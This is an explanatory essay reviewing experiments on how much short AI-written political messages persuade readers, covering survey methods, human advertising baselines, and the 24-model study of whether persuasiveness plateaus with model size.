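# Is There a Ceiling on How Persuasive a Short AI-Written Text Can Be?

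## What would it mean for a short text to reach a persuasive ceiling?

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce new text. It can write a readable paragraph arguing for the abolition of the US electoral college within seconds. Over the past few years, researchers have found that such paragraphs change readers' minds by a modest amount on average, but nobody has settled how large the effect can become. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, describe industry leaders' warnings that models could keep becoming more persuasive, but their own experiment, which compared messages from 24 models, suggested that a ceiling was approaching.

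Persuasion here means an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. This definition comes from *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). It applies whether or not a model can intend anything, because the intention can be that of the person who instructs the model.

Whether there is a ceiling matters because language models make text cheap to produce. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list speed and low cost among the ways these systems could affect opinion, regardless of each text's quality. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-affiliated website with ties to Russia, reports that the site published more disinformation after adopting AI tools and that its articles remained as persuasive as before. As a first approximation, the immediate influence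 of such a campaign is the number of people who read a text multiplied by the average effect of one reading. If that average effect has a ceiling, better models mostly help a propagandist reach more people, but if it has none, whoever controls the strongest model gets more persuasive text as well as more of it. The total effect could also be very small because, as Jones and Bergen point out, AI messages may not improve on the best human ones, and opposing campaigns may cancel out.

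### Messages, conversations and models

The supposed ceiling concerns static messages, which are single texts that the reader cannot answer. In these experiments they usually run to about 200 words. A conversation is a written exchange of several turns between a person and a persuader, human or AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants read one 200-word message, while others exchanged between two and ten turns with a model. Conversations are a useful comparison because they show how much similar readers change their views when the format changes.

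Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The smallest models in these studies have under a hundred million parameters and the largest have hundreds of billions or more, though companies often keep the number secret. Some researchers instead use training compute, the amount of calculation done in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and how much text the model processed.

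Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It usually teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it can also be aimed directly at persuasion. In their study of conversation, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each candidate reply would change a person's belief, and then sent the reply with the highest score.

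The effects of size and post-training are easy to confuse because a company's largest model has often had the most elaborate post-training too. A fair test of size has to hold post-training constant. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their experiment on static messages by training all 22 of their openly available models on the same instruction data.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide, describes these as experiments inside a survey, in which chance decides what each respondent sees. Why not simply ask people how much a text changed their mind? Because, the guide warns, their answers may be neither accurate nor truthful. The design used for static messages avoids the question:

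1. Researchers choose some policy positions, such as "The U.S. should abolish the electoral college", and ask a model for an argument of around 200 words in favour of each.
2. They recruit adults online, ask about their background and politics, and turn away anyone who fails an attention check.
3. A computer assigns each participant at random to one position, and then either to a group that reads one message about it or to a control group that reads nothing.
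4. Everyone rates their agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the readers' average.

The result of the subtraction is the persuasive effect:

persuasive effect = mean agreement among readers − mean agreement in the control group

If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 56, the persuasive effect is 6 points. Researchers don't need to know what the readers thought beforehand, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start. The difference between them afterwards comes from the message and some chance variation.

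Measured effects are noisier than one might expect. Suppose people's responses have a standard deviation of 30 points, an invented but reasonable figure. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a measured effect of 6 points runs from about 2 to about 10. With 5,000 in each group, it narrows to roughly 5 to 7. Researchers can narrow it further by adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge, but they still need a great many readers to tell a 6-point message from a 7-point one.

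Versions of the design differ in ways that affect comparisons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic instead of doing nothing. All versions share the limitation that researchers put the text in front of people and pay them for their time. EGAP cautions that effects measured in a survey may not carry over to the world outside.

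### Why six points is not six per cent

A 6-point effect does not mean that 6% of people changed sides, as a few invented readers show. In this example, any answer above 50 counts as support and any answer below 50 counts as opposition.

Suppose half the readers would have answered 30 without the message, and half 70. If the message raises each answer by 6 points, to 36 and 76, the average rises from 50 to 56 but nobody changes sides. If half would instead have answered 47 and half 53, the same increase takes them to 53 and 59. The average again rises from 50 to 56, but this time half of all the readers have moved from opposition to support. A 6-point rise would mean that exactly 6% of readers changed sides only in a rather odd case, such as one where everyone starts at either 0 or 100 and six in every hundred readers move from 0 to 100.

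Researchers can't distinguish these cases by comparing the two averages. In the standard design, each participant gives one rating, either with or without the message, so the experiment estimates the average effect across the group without observing how any individual changes.

Researchers who want to know the share of people on each side have to count it separately. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early large language model, and recorded both an average score from 0 to 100 and the percentage of respondents who agreed with the article's main claim. That percentage was 24.4% without an article and 43.5% with one. This 19-percentage-point rise can't be compared directly with, say, a 6-point rise in an average score, because the units differ. On the study's five-step scale, moving from "neither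 agree nor disagree" to "agree" and moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" both raise a reader's score by 25 points, but only the first increases the percentage who agree.

The conversation experiments of 2026 show the same gap between the two measures. In the first, AI shifted average agreement by about 13 points relative to the control group. Of the initial opponents who talked to an AI, 48% ended up in support. The 48% describes opponents only, and it includes anyone who would have switched sides after a chat about something else.

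Accounts written for the public can confuse the two measures. An article from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, correctly reported that the messages in the experiment on model size moved opinions by 5.77 points on average, but it then added that "a 5-point swing, applied across millions of voters, can decide elections". A swing among voters is measured as a share of votes, whereas the experiment measured the average change in agreement with policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and nobody in it cast a vote.

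### Three curves

Whether there is a ceiling depends on how the persuasive effect changes as some input grows, such as the length of the text or the effort that goes into it. Most of the debate so far has been about model size. The table shows three possible answers, using invented numbers for the persuasive effect in points.

| Parameters (billions) | Straight line | Logarithmic curve | Curve with a maximum of 8 |
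|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 42.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 406 (impossible) | 10.0 | 7.7 |

On the straight line, each additional billion parameters adds about 0.04 points. This soon leads to impossible results, since a control group that averages 50 leaves only 50 points to gain.

The logarithmic curve follows the formula effect = 2 + 2 × log₁₀(N), where N is the number of parameters in billions. Every tenfold increase in N adds 2 points. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2 points, but adding 2 more takes another 90 billion, so each extra parameter adds less than the one before. The curve still has no maximum, so on this curve a large enough model could produce an effect of any size.

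The last column follows effect = 8 / (1 + (10/N)^0.477). It rises at a similar pace at first, then levels off towards a limit of 8 points, called an asymptote, without reaching it.

The first three rows of the two curved columns are identical. Between those sizes, the curves are never more than a tenth of a point apart, and measuring a single effect that precisely would take around 700,000 people per group, given the spread of opinion assumed earlier. Tests on models of up to 100 billion parameters would therefore give no good reason to prefer either curve. The curves diverge noticeably only beyond that range, where the difference matters most, and by 10,000 billion parameters they are more than 2 points apart.

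Real data have the same weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several curves to their results on model size. A curve with a maximum fit best, by a modest margin, and implied that far larger models would gain only about 1 point. A power law, which has no maximum, fit slightly worse and implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

People often use the word "ceiling" for three separate claims. The first is that returns diminish, which is true of both curved columns. The second is that the effect levels off at a maximum far below 100, where the scale ends, which is true only of the last column. The third is that today's systems have already reached that maximum, which does not follow from the other two. In the last column, for example, a model with 100 billion parameters achieves only three quarters of the maximum effect.

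An early version of the paper on model size shows how easily these ideas are confused. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) fitted a logarithmic curve and inferred an "imminent ceiling", but a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. The published version refers to an "effective ceiling", which is easier to defend. On the logarithmic curve in the table, going from 6 points to 20 would take a model ten million times larger, which nobody is about to build. Two more tenfold increases in size would still add 4 points, though, so whether the ceiling is "effective" depends on how steep the curve is and how much larger models become.

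A ceiling can also be specific to one input, such as model size. If larger models stop writing more persuasive paragraphs, the returns to size have reached a ceiling, but different post-training or a different kind of text could still increase persuasion.

### Where a limit could lie

If the persuasive effect does level off, the cause could be the text itself. At twenty words a claim, a two-hundred-word text has room for only ten claims. And once a paragraph is clear, stays on topic and argues for the intended side, a better writer may find little left to improve.

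The cause could instead lie in the reader. People come to a message with loyalties and prior knowledge, and sometimes they don't read it closely. Some have already heard the arguments, so a text that repeats them has little further effect, however well it puts them. In their study of conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication that posit "hard psychological limits to human persuadability".

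The ceiling could also come from the measurement scale, because a reader who already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points.

The limit could lie in the text, the reader or the measurement scale, and each possibility leads to a different prediction. If the text is the limit, a longer text or the chance to reply should produce a larger effect with the same readers and the same scale. If the reader is the limit, the effect would eventually stop growing in every format, though perhaps at different levels. If the scale is the limit, the effect should stall mainly among people who already agreed, and a scale with more room at the top would detect changes that the old one missed. All three limits can also apply at once, so removing one may raise the effect only slightly.

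## How far does one short message move people, whoever writes it?

Political scientists have tested many of the brief messages that campaigns use to change minds, and the results give a baseline for AI. If professional persuaders typically move people by a point or two, six points is a fairly large effect for an AI-written paragraph, and a levelling-off near six looks less like a shortcoming of AI. Much of the human evidence comes from video advertisements, so it is only a rough guide to what a paragraph can do.

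### Advertisements for candidates

In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) repeatedly ran nearly the same experiment during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either current campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidate from 1 to 5 and said how they planned to vote. In total, the researchers tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people.

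On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the direction its makers wanted, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Planned votes moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average came from mixing very effective advertisements with ones that backfired. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. The researchers estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 on the five-point scale, or just under 2 points out of 100. This is small but larger than the average effect, so some advertisements may have been several times as effective as the typical one.

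The individual results show how chance can make a message look powerful. One advertisement seemed to backfire by nearly 0.5 on the five-point scale, while the most successful seemed to gain 0.432, according to the paper's *Errata* (about 12 and 11 points out of 100). Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, theorists would have had a few striking effects to explain and would not have known about the dozens of unremarkable ones. A single experiment in which a paragraph moves people by 11 points deserves suspicion for the same reason.

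One election between two very famous candidates is a narrow test. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a much larger archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. It holds 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements supported Democrats or opposed Republicans. Swayable shared every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not hide advertisements that failed.

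Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers rescaled these answers to 0–100. "Downballot" in the table means contests below the presidency, such as those for the Senate. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

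| Elections | Advertisements | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Range for about 95% of advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, downballot | 137 | 2.3 | 1.4 | −0.6 to 5.1 |
| 2020, downballot | 189 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 292 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The average effect in 2018 was almost three times the average in the 2020 presidential race, although the same company ran the tests. The 2018 video advertisements moved people by more than the point and a half or so that might have looked like the limit from the presidential results alone. The 2018 figure needs some caution, because some surveys that year let people answer "no opinion". The main analysis excludes people who gave that answer, and those who had watched the placebo gave it more often.

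Hewitt and colleagues tested whether features that academics or campaign consultants considered important could predict which advertisements would do best. Research assistants coded each advertisement for these features, including tone, messenger, emotional appeal, production quality and use of facts. In 39 comparisons across elections, the only consistent result was that pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate in 2020, and they had no consistent advantage in winning votes. Campaigns can still find their better advertisements by testing them, but they apparently can't identify them from features like these.

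### Outside the survey

In field experiments, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choice of candidate with that of voters who weren't contacted. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments and estimated an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine more with a national canvassing organisation, and the average was again zero. Zero was also their best guess for television and online advertising, but they had less evidence there.

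Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and compared the Democratic vote share between precincts, the small districts where Americans vote. They found only a small effect, and their estimate was fairly precise.

Opponents' replies to each message probably don't explain these disappointing results. In most of these experiments, the campaign contacted individual voters chosen at random, so a rival could hardly have aimed its replies at exactly those people without knowing who they were.

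Kalla and Broockman attribute the zero effect in general elections to the information voters already have. By the end of the campaign, people have come across most of the arguments and kept the ones they care about. The party label on the ballot also usually leads them to the same choice as a careful study of the candidates would, so one more leaflet adds nothing they can use. Party labels give no such help in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or in ballot measures, where the public votes on a policy, and campaign contact did persuade voters in those contests. It also had some effect many months before a general election, but this faded before polling day.

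Some voters can be persuaded even when the average effect in a general election is zero. In one state, the canvassers used early experiments to identify the groups they were persuading, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. However, these were conversations rather than static messages, and the strategy didn't work in every election.

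### The first AI messages

Early experiments with language models tested whether AI-written arguments could change political opinions at all. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reported it in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest.

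In three experiments, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. Some read an argument written by an AI model. In the first two experiments, others read an argument by a member of the public. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. In the third experiment, the AI messages raised support by 3.2 points on average across four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

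Neither comparison showed a clear difference between the human and AI messages. For the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 1.6 points to an AI lead of 2.1. With intervals this wide, either could easily have had an undetected advantage equal to a quarter of the whole effect, so the results suggest that the two were similar but don't show that they were equally persuasive.

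However, participants thought the writers behind the AI messages were better informed, more logical and less angry, and that the human writers were more distinctive and more inclined to tell stories. About 94% of those who read an AI message assumed that a human had written it. The two styles still had about the same effect, which is what we would expect if the limit lies in the reader. It could also happen if each style had different strengths that roughly balanced.

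The same data offer some evidence that the top of the measurement scale did not hold the effect down. In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, Bai and colleagues found that AI messages moved people further when they already supported the policy. The difference was about 0.05 points for each point of initial support, so a reader who started at 80 would gain about 3 points more than one who started at 20. If the top of the scale had been limiting the effect, readers who started closer to it should have gained less.

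Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3 propaganda in the same period. Noels and colleagues describe the AI articles as nearly as effective as human propaganda on the same topics. Later experiments used stronger models and, in one case, stronger human opponents. According to the same survey, Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4's political messages about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, and Durmus and colleagues found that arguments from Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, performed similarly to human ones.

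AI models from different generations have tied with both members of the public and professional consultants, which is a little surprising because those are very different standards to match. But the experiments used different topics and messages, so they don't show that amateurs write as persuasively as professionals. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to improve on a generic AI message: fitting it to the individual reader, and using interaction to encourage readers to think. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

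### Pooling the comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and produced 12 estimates, some from the experiments on policy messages and GPT-3 propaganda. To put results from different scales into a common unit, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's responses, with a small correction for sample size.

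The pooled difference was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. With the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier, this is 0.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and the interval runs from a human lead of about 1.4 points to an AI lead of about 2.8. The result doesn't measure how far either AI or humans moved people, since the difference would be equally small if both moved them by about 1 point or by about 20.

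The average also combines rather different experiments. Only seven of the 12 estimates concern static messages, all from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two of those seven measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues calculated that about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. AI may therefore have been more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others, even though the average shows no difference.

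They tried to work out which settings favoured AI. On its own, the format of the message made no significant difference. When they analysed format, model and subject together, static messages were worse for AI than interactive ones by 0.49 of a standard deviation. That would be about 15 points on the scale used above, more than twice the effect of a typical AI paragraph in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on model size. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also came out ahead of GPT-4 in this analysis. It estimated six coefficients from only 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may have overfitted, which means the results may reflect chance features of these particular studies.

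Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and the tie between AI and humans did not last in conversation. One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), had already found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than people who had incentives to persuade. By June 2026, researchers quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) had found AI more persuasive than the best-prepared experts they could recruit, and they reported that training the humans did not appear to close the gap. These results concern conversation, so they do not overturn the older comparisons of static messages.

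### Candidates and policies

Across these experiments, a single message moves opinions of well-known candidates by about 1 point and opinions of policies by about 2 to 6. This is presumably because people have already made up their minds about presidential candidates, but many have given little thought to policies such as automatic voter registration, so a new argument makes up a larger share of what they know about the issue.

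But the candidate experiments mostly used videos while the policy experiments used text, and they also differed in participants, years and questions. Comparisons within one research programme are safer, and they only partly support the explanation. In the Swayable archive, advertisements in the 2020 presidential race had smaller effects than those in that year's less prominent downballot races, as expected, but the gap was only about 0.3 points. The gap between the downballot races of 2018 and those of 2020 was larger. Familiarity may partly explain that gap too, since Hewitt and colleagues suspect that many people chose "no opinion" in 2018 because they did not know the candidates.

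In the 2016 experiments, however, Coppock and colleagues estimated that advertisements changed ratings of candidates more in the general election than in the primaries, by 0.123 on the five-point scale, or about 3 points out of 100. The opposite would be expected if advertisements worked better on less informed voters, because primary voters knew less about the candidates and had no party label to separate them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It doesn't establish that familiar candidates are easier to promote or attack, but it also doesn't support the idea that unfamiliar ones always are.

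Effects also varied by policy. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the AI messages about smoking had twice the effect of those about assault weapons, a subject on which Americans are much more divided by party. This fits Kalla and Broockman's account of party labels, since people who already know where their side stands have less use for another argument. But the evidence is weak. The difference was 1.8 points, and combining the two published intervals gives a range from about −0.2 to 3.9, which includes zero.

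A message's topic could also distort comparisons between models. The 2022 messages moved people by 2 to 4 points, while those in the later experiment on model size moved them by nearly 6 on average. Better models may explain some of the increase, but the different set of policies may also explain some of it.

### Facts

A short text can move people far when it states a plain fact. For example, a hypothetical reader might be fairly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and rate her agreement at 80 out of 100. After she reads in an encyclopedia that the capital is Canberra, her rating might drop to 5. One sentence would then have moved her by 75 points without any rhetorical skill.

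The example is trivial, but it shows that a short text can change a reader's view a lot, which rules out a universal limit of 6 points, or even of 50. The reader changes her view so much because she has no stake in the answer, trusts the source and needs only one piece of information to settle the question. An argument about the electoral college usually has none of these advantages. A reader may accept all its facts but weigh them differently, or may have other reasons for her view that the text doesn't address.

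In Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment on political facts, an article by GPT-3 raised the share of people who agreed with its main claim by 19 percentage points. An increase that large could come from a modest change in average agreement. If 19% of people had each moved up one 25-point step, from neutral to agreement, and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by only about 4.8 points, roughly as much as with an ordinary policy message. The actual increase in the average may have been much larger.

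*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* also tested factual beliefs, but in conversation. Participants answered quiz questions for a reward while a human or a model tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for the right answer, which raised participants' accuracy, and when it argued for the wrong one, which lowered it. People can evidently be talked out of correct answers as well as mistaken ones, at least on questions where they aren't strongly attached to their answers.

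Conspiracy theories are a harder case because believers may be strongly attached to the factual claims these theories make. Jones and Bergen describe work by Costello and colleagues, who found that dialogues with a model reduced belief in such theories. Costello and colleagues partly credit the model's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory and of the usual counterarguments, which an ordinary person would probably not know. In a dialogue, the model can find out which version a person believes before it replies. Someone writing a fixed paragraph has to guess, so this result is weak evidence about what a brief correction could do.

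A single political message usually moves people by an average of zero to about 6 points, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the averages in the Swayable archive differed almost threefold between elections, and the right sentence can correct a mistaken belief about a capital city. So if larger models do stop at around 6 points on policy questions, that limit applies to a particular combination of subject, reader and format, not to persuasion in general.

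## Do larger models write more persuasive paragraphs?

Larger models write more persuasive paragraphs on average, but much of the gain seems to occur at the small end, where models often fail to write a usable paragraph. Most of what researchers know about this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on model size, and the case for a ceiling depends on how one interprets a few of its numbers.

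### The 24-model experiment

Over five weeks in April and May 2024, the researchers recruited 25,982 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. They tested 22 openly available models from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. A family is one developer's set of models in several sizes, usually with a similar design and similar training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to isolating the effect of size. The other two models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial systems of the time. The researchers didn't know their sizes, so they assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They meant this as a low guess, since unconfirmed reports put the figure around 1.7 trillion.

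Each model wrote three messages on each of ten policy issues, for a total of 720. The messages argued for both left-leaning and right-leaning positions, such as voting rights for convicted felons and tighter border restrictions. For comparison, the researchers used ten human-written messages, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment.

Three-quarters of the participants read an AI message, 5% read a human one and 20% read nothing. The computer split those who read AI messages equally among four groups of models, sorted by size, rather than among the 24 individual models. The group of smallest models had 14 members, so each of them had only about 350 readers, while each of the four largest models had about 2,400.

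A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. One unit means multiplying the size by about 2.72, which isn't a step anyone thinks in, so it helps to convert it. A tenfold increase is 2.303 units:

1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size

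The confidence interval converts to a range of about 1.5 to 4.3 points. A doubling in size adds about 0.9.

The trend held when the researchers compared models within families, assumed different sizes for the two commercial models, and left out the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent. Their participants were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. If such people are easier to persuade, the study probably overestimates every model's effect, but the researchers see no particular reason why its estimate of how persuasiveness changes with model size would be wrong.

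The paper also compared pairs of models and found neither commercial model significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and is at least 40 times smaller if the paper's assumptions about their size are right. But this comparison could easily have missed a real advantage of 3 points. With about 350 readers for the small model and the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.4 points either way. Qwen1.5-7B was also one of fourteen small models, and the best of fourteen noisy results is probably partly due to luck. The slope is a better guide than any single pair because it uses all the models.

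The slope varied widely between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 across the ten issues and an average of 1.26. In their preprint, the researchers give affirmative action as an issue where messages had little effect and larger models added little, and veterans' healthcare as one where both the effect and the gain from size were much bigger. They suggest that larger models may increase the effect by a similar proportion on every issue. If doubling a model's size makes its messages, say, 15% more effective everywhere, an issue on which people move twice as far will also show twice the gain in points. Whether or not this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect the same ceiling for every issue.

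### 2.9 points or less than 1?

Some later accounts report a much smaller gain from model size. Jones and Bergen, citing a personal communication from Hackenburg, report that a model with 30 trillion parameters might be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, or about 0.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. Bocconi University puts the gain from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters at less than 1 point.

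The two figures are compatible. The published article keeps the preprint's slope, so 2.9 points is still the average gain per tenfold increase in model size across the models in the experiment. The smaller figure is a forecast for models beyond that range, based on a different curve that the researchers fitted to the same data and added to the published version.

This second curve, called log-logistic, has the same general form as the curve with a maximum of 8 in the earlier table of invented numbers. With model size on a logarithmic axis, it looks like a stretched S. The smallest models gain little from growth, mid-sized models gain a lot, and the largest gain very little. The slope can therefore average 2.9 overall and still be under 1 for the largest models, provided it is steeper in the middle.

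The logarithmic and log-logistic curves are easy to mix up. Jones and Bergen describe the trend as logarithmic and put the largest models at about 10 points, but say that reaching even 15 would take many orders of magnitude more parameters. On the logarithmic curve, which rises 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the extra 5 points would take roughly 50 times as many parameters, or less than two orders of magnitude. Their claim fits the log-logistic curve instead.

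It is unclear which curve to trust beyond 300 billion parameters. The researchers compared five, and the table shows how far each fell behind the best one. AIC and BIC score how well a curve fits, with a penalty for having more adjustable numbers. BIC's penalty is heavier in a sample this large. For the last column, the researchers left out one language model at a time, refitted the curve and checked how well it predicted the missing model's average.

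| Curve | Has a maximum? | AIC behind best | BIC behind best | Prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve scores moderately better than the logarithmic one on AIC but only slightly better on BIC, and their prediction errors differ by less than a tenth of a point. Saturating growth is by far the worst curve, even though it levels off as the log-logistic curve does, so the data don't favour just any curve with a maximum.

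Another of the researchers' checks gives weak evidence against a plateau. If gains shrink faster than a logarithmic trend predicts, the line should bend downwards on a logarithmic axis. The researchers added squared and cubed terms to allow for a bend, and neither improved the fit significantly. With only 24 models, the test could have missed a real bend, but this analysis alone gives no grounds for claiming a ceiling.

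The strength of the evidence for a plateau also depends heavily on the sizes of the two commercial models, which are only rumoured. When the researchers assumed that these models had 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the AIC lead of the curves that level off grew to between 15 and 25. This makes sense, because spreading the same persuasive effects over a wider range of sizes makes the top of the curve flatter.

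Those two are also the only models that the researchers did not post-train themselves. If their makers' post-training had made them less persuasive, the curve would look flat at the top even if size still helped. The researchers think this is unlikely because persuasion is close to skills that companies want, such as argument and creative writing, and because both models wrote every message they were asked for. A pilot study also gives this view some support, since Meta's own post-trained version of Llama-2-7B was not significantly more or less persuasive than three versions that the researchers had trained on public data. But with 2,325 participants, the pilot could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points.

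Diminishing returns are well established in this experiment, while the flat top is a reasonable guess.

### The 12-point ceiling

Both versions of the paper put the ceiling at about 12 points, averaged across the issues. Neither derives this number in its main text, and it can't have come from the preprint's logarithmic curve, which has no upper limit.

The log-logistic curve leads to roughly the preprint's figure of 12 points. Jones and Bergen's figure for the largest models is 10 points, and the forecast gains are under 1 point for the first tenfold increase and 1.25 in total for two. If the first increase adds 0.8 and the second 0.45, the second gain is a little over half the first. If that pattern continues, all later increases together add only about 0.6, and the total approaches a limit just under 12. However, the split between 0.8 and 0.45 is a guess, and the preprint gave its figure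 before the researchers had published this curve, so the match may be a coincidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their average effect of 5.77 points belongs to a model with 37.9 billion parameters. With a slope of 1.26, a model with 300 billion would then reach only 8.4 points, well short of 10. But 37.9 billion is probably the ordinary average of the 24 model sizes, which the two commercial models pull upwards, whereas the analysis uses the logarithms of the sizes. Fourteen of the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the average of the logarithms must correspond to a size below about 18 billion. If the 5.77 points belong to a model of that size, the line reaches at least 9.3 points at 300 billion, which is much closer to Jones and Bergen's figure.

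The supposed 12-point ceiling would limit the average effect of a model's messages, but individual messages vary widely around that average. The researchers estimated a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages, after accounting for the model and the issue. For an average model on an average issue, about 95% of messages would have true effects between −1 and 12.5 points. Some of this spread comes from botched messages at the low end, but it still suggests that a few messages from average models were already close to the ceiling. The researchers add that training a model to persuade could raise the ceiling, since none of their models had been trained to do so.

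### Writing a usable paragraph

To understand why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers measured several features of the messages, including their length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, and use of moral and emotional language. Only one feature, much more basic than these, significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

Each message received a task completion score of up to three points: one for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for staying on the assigned topic, and one for arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the full set.

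Models whose messages met an average of 2 or fewer of the 3 criteria had no estimated persuasive effect, and nearly all the persuasion came from models that averaged between 2.5 and 3. A model can average 2 by failing one criterion in every message, for instance by always arguing for the wrong side, and such messages are unlikely to persuade.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every usable message moves readers by 8 points and every failed one has no effect. A model that succeeds half the time would average 4 points, one that succeeds 90% of the time would average 7.2, and one that always succeeds would average 8. Larger models would look more persuasive even if their usable paragraphs were no better than those of smaller models. Persuasiveness would stop rising with size once models always succeeded, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had perfect scores.

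When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion. The preprint concluded that larger models were more persuasive only to the extent that they completed the task more reliably. The published article is more cautious and calls task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size might affect persuasion. Bocconi University's summary omits this caution and describes the advantage as "just" a matter of legible, on-target messages.

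The caution was warranted because task completion was not randomly assigned. Larger models write more coherently, but they also know more facts and probably choose better arguments. These abilities tend to improve together, so adjusting for one removes some of the influence of the others. With only 24 models, whose size and task completion rise together, the two effects are hard to separate, and a slope that is "not significant" may still be above zero.

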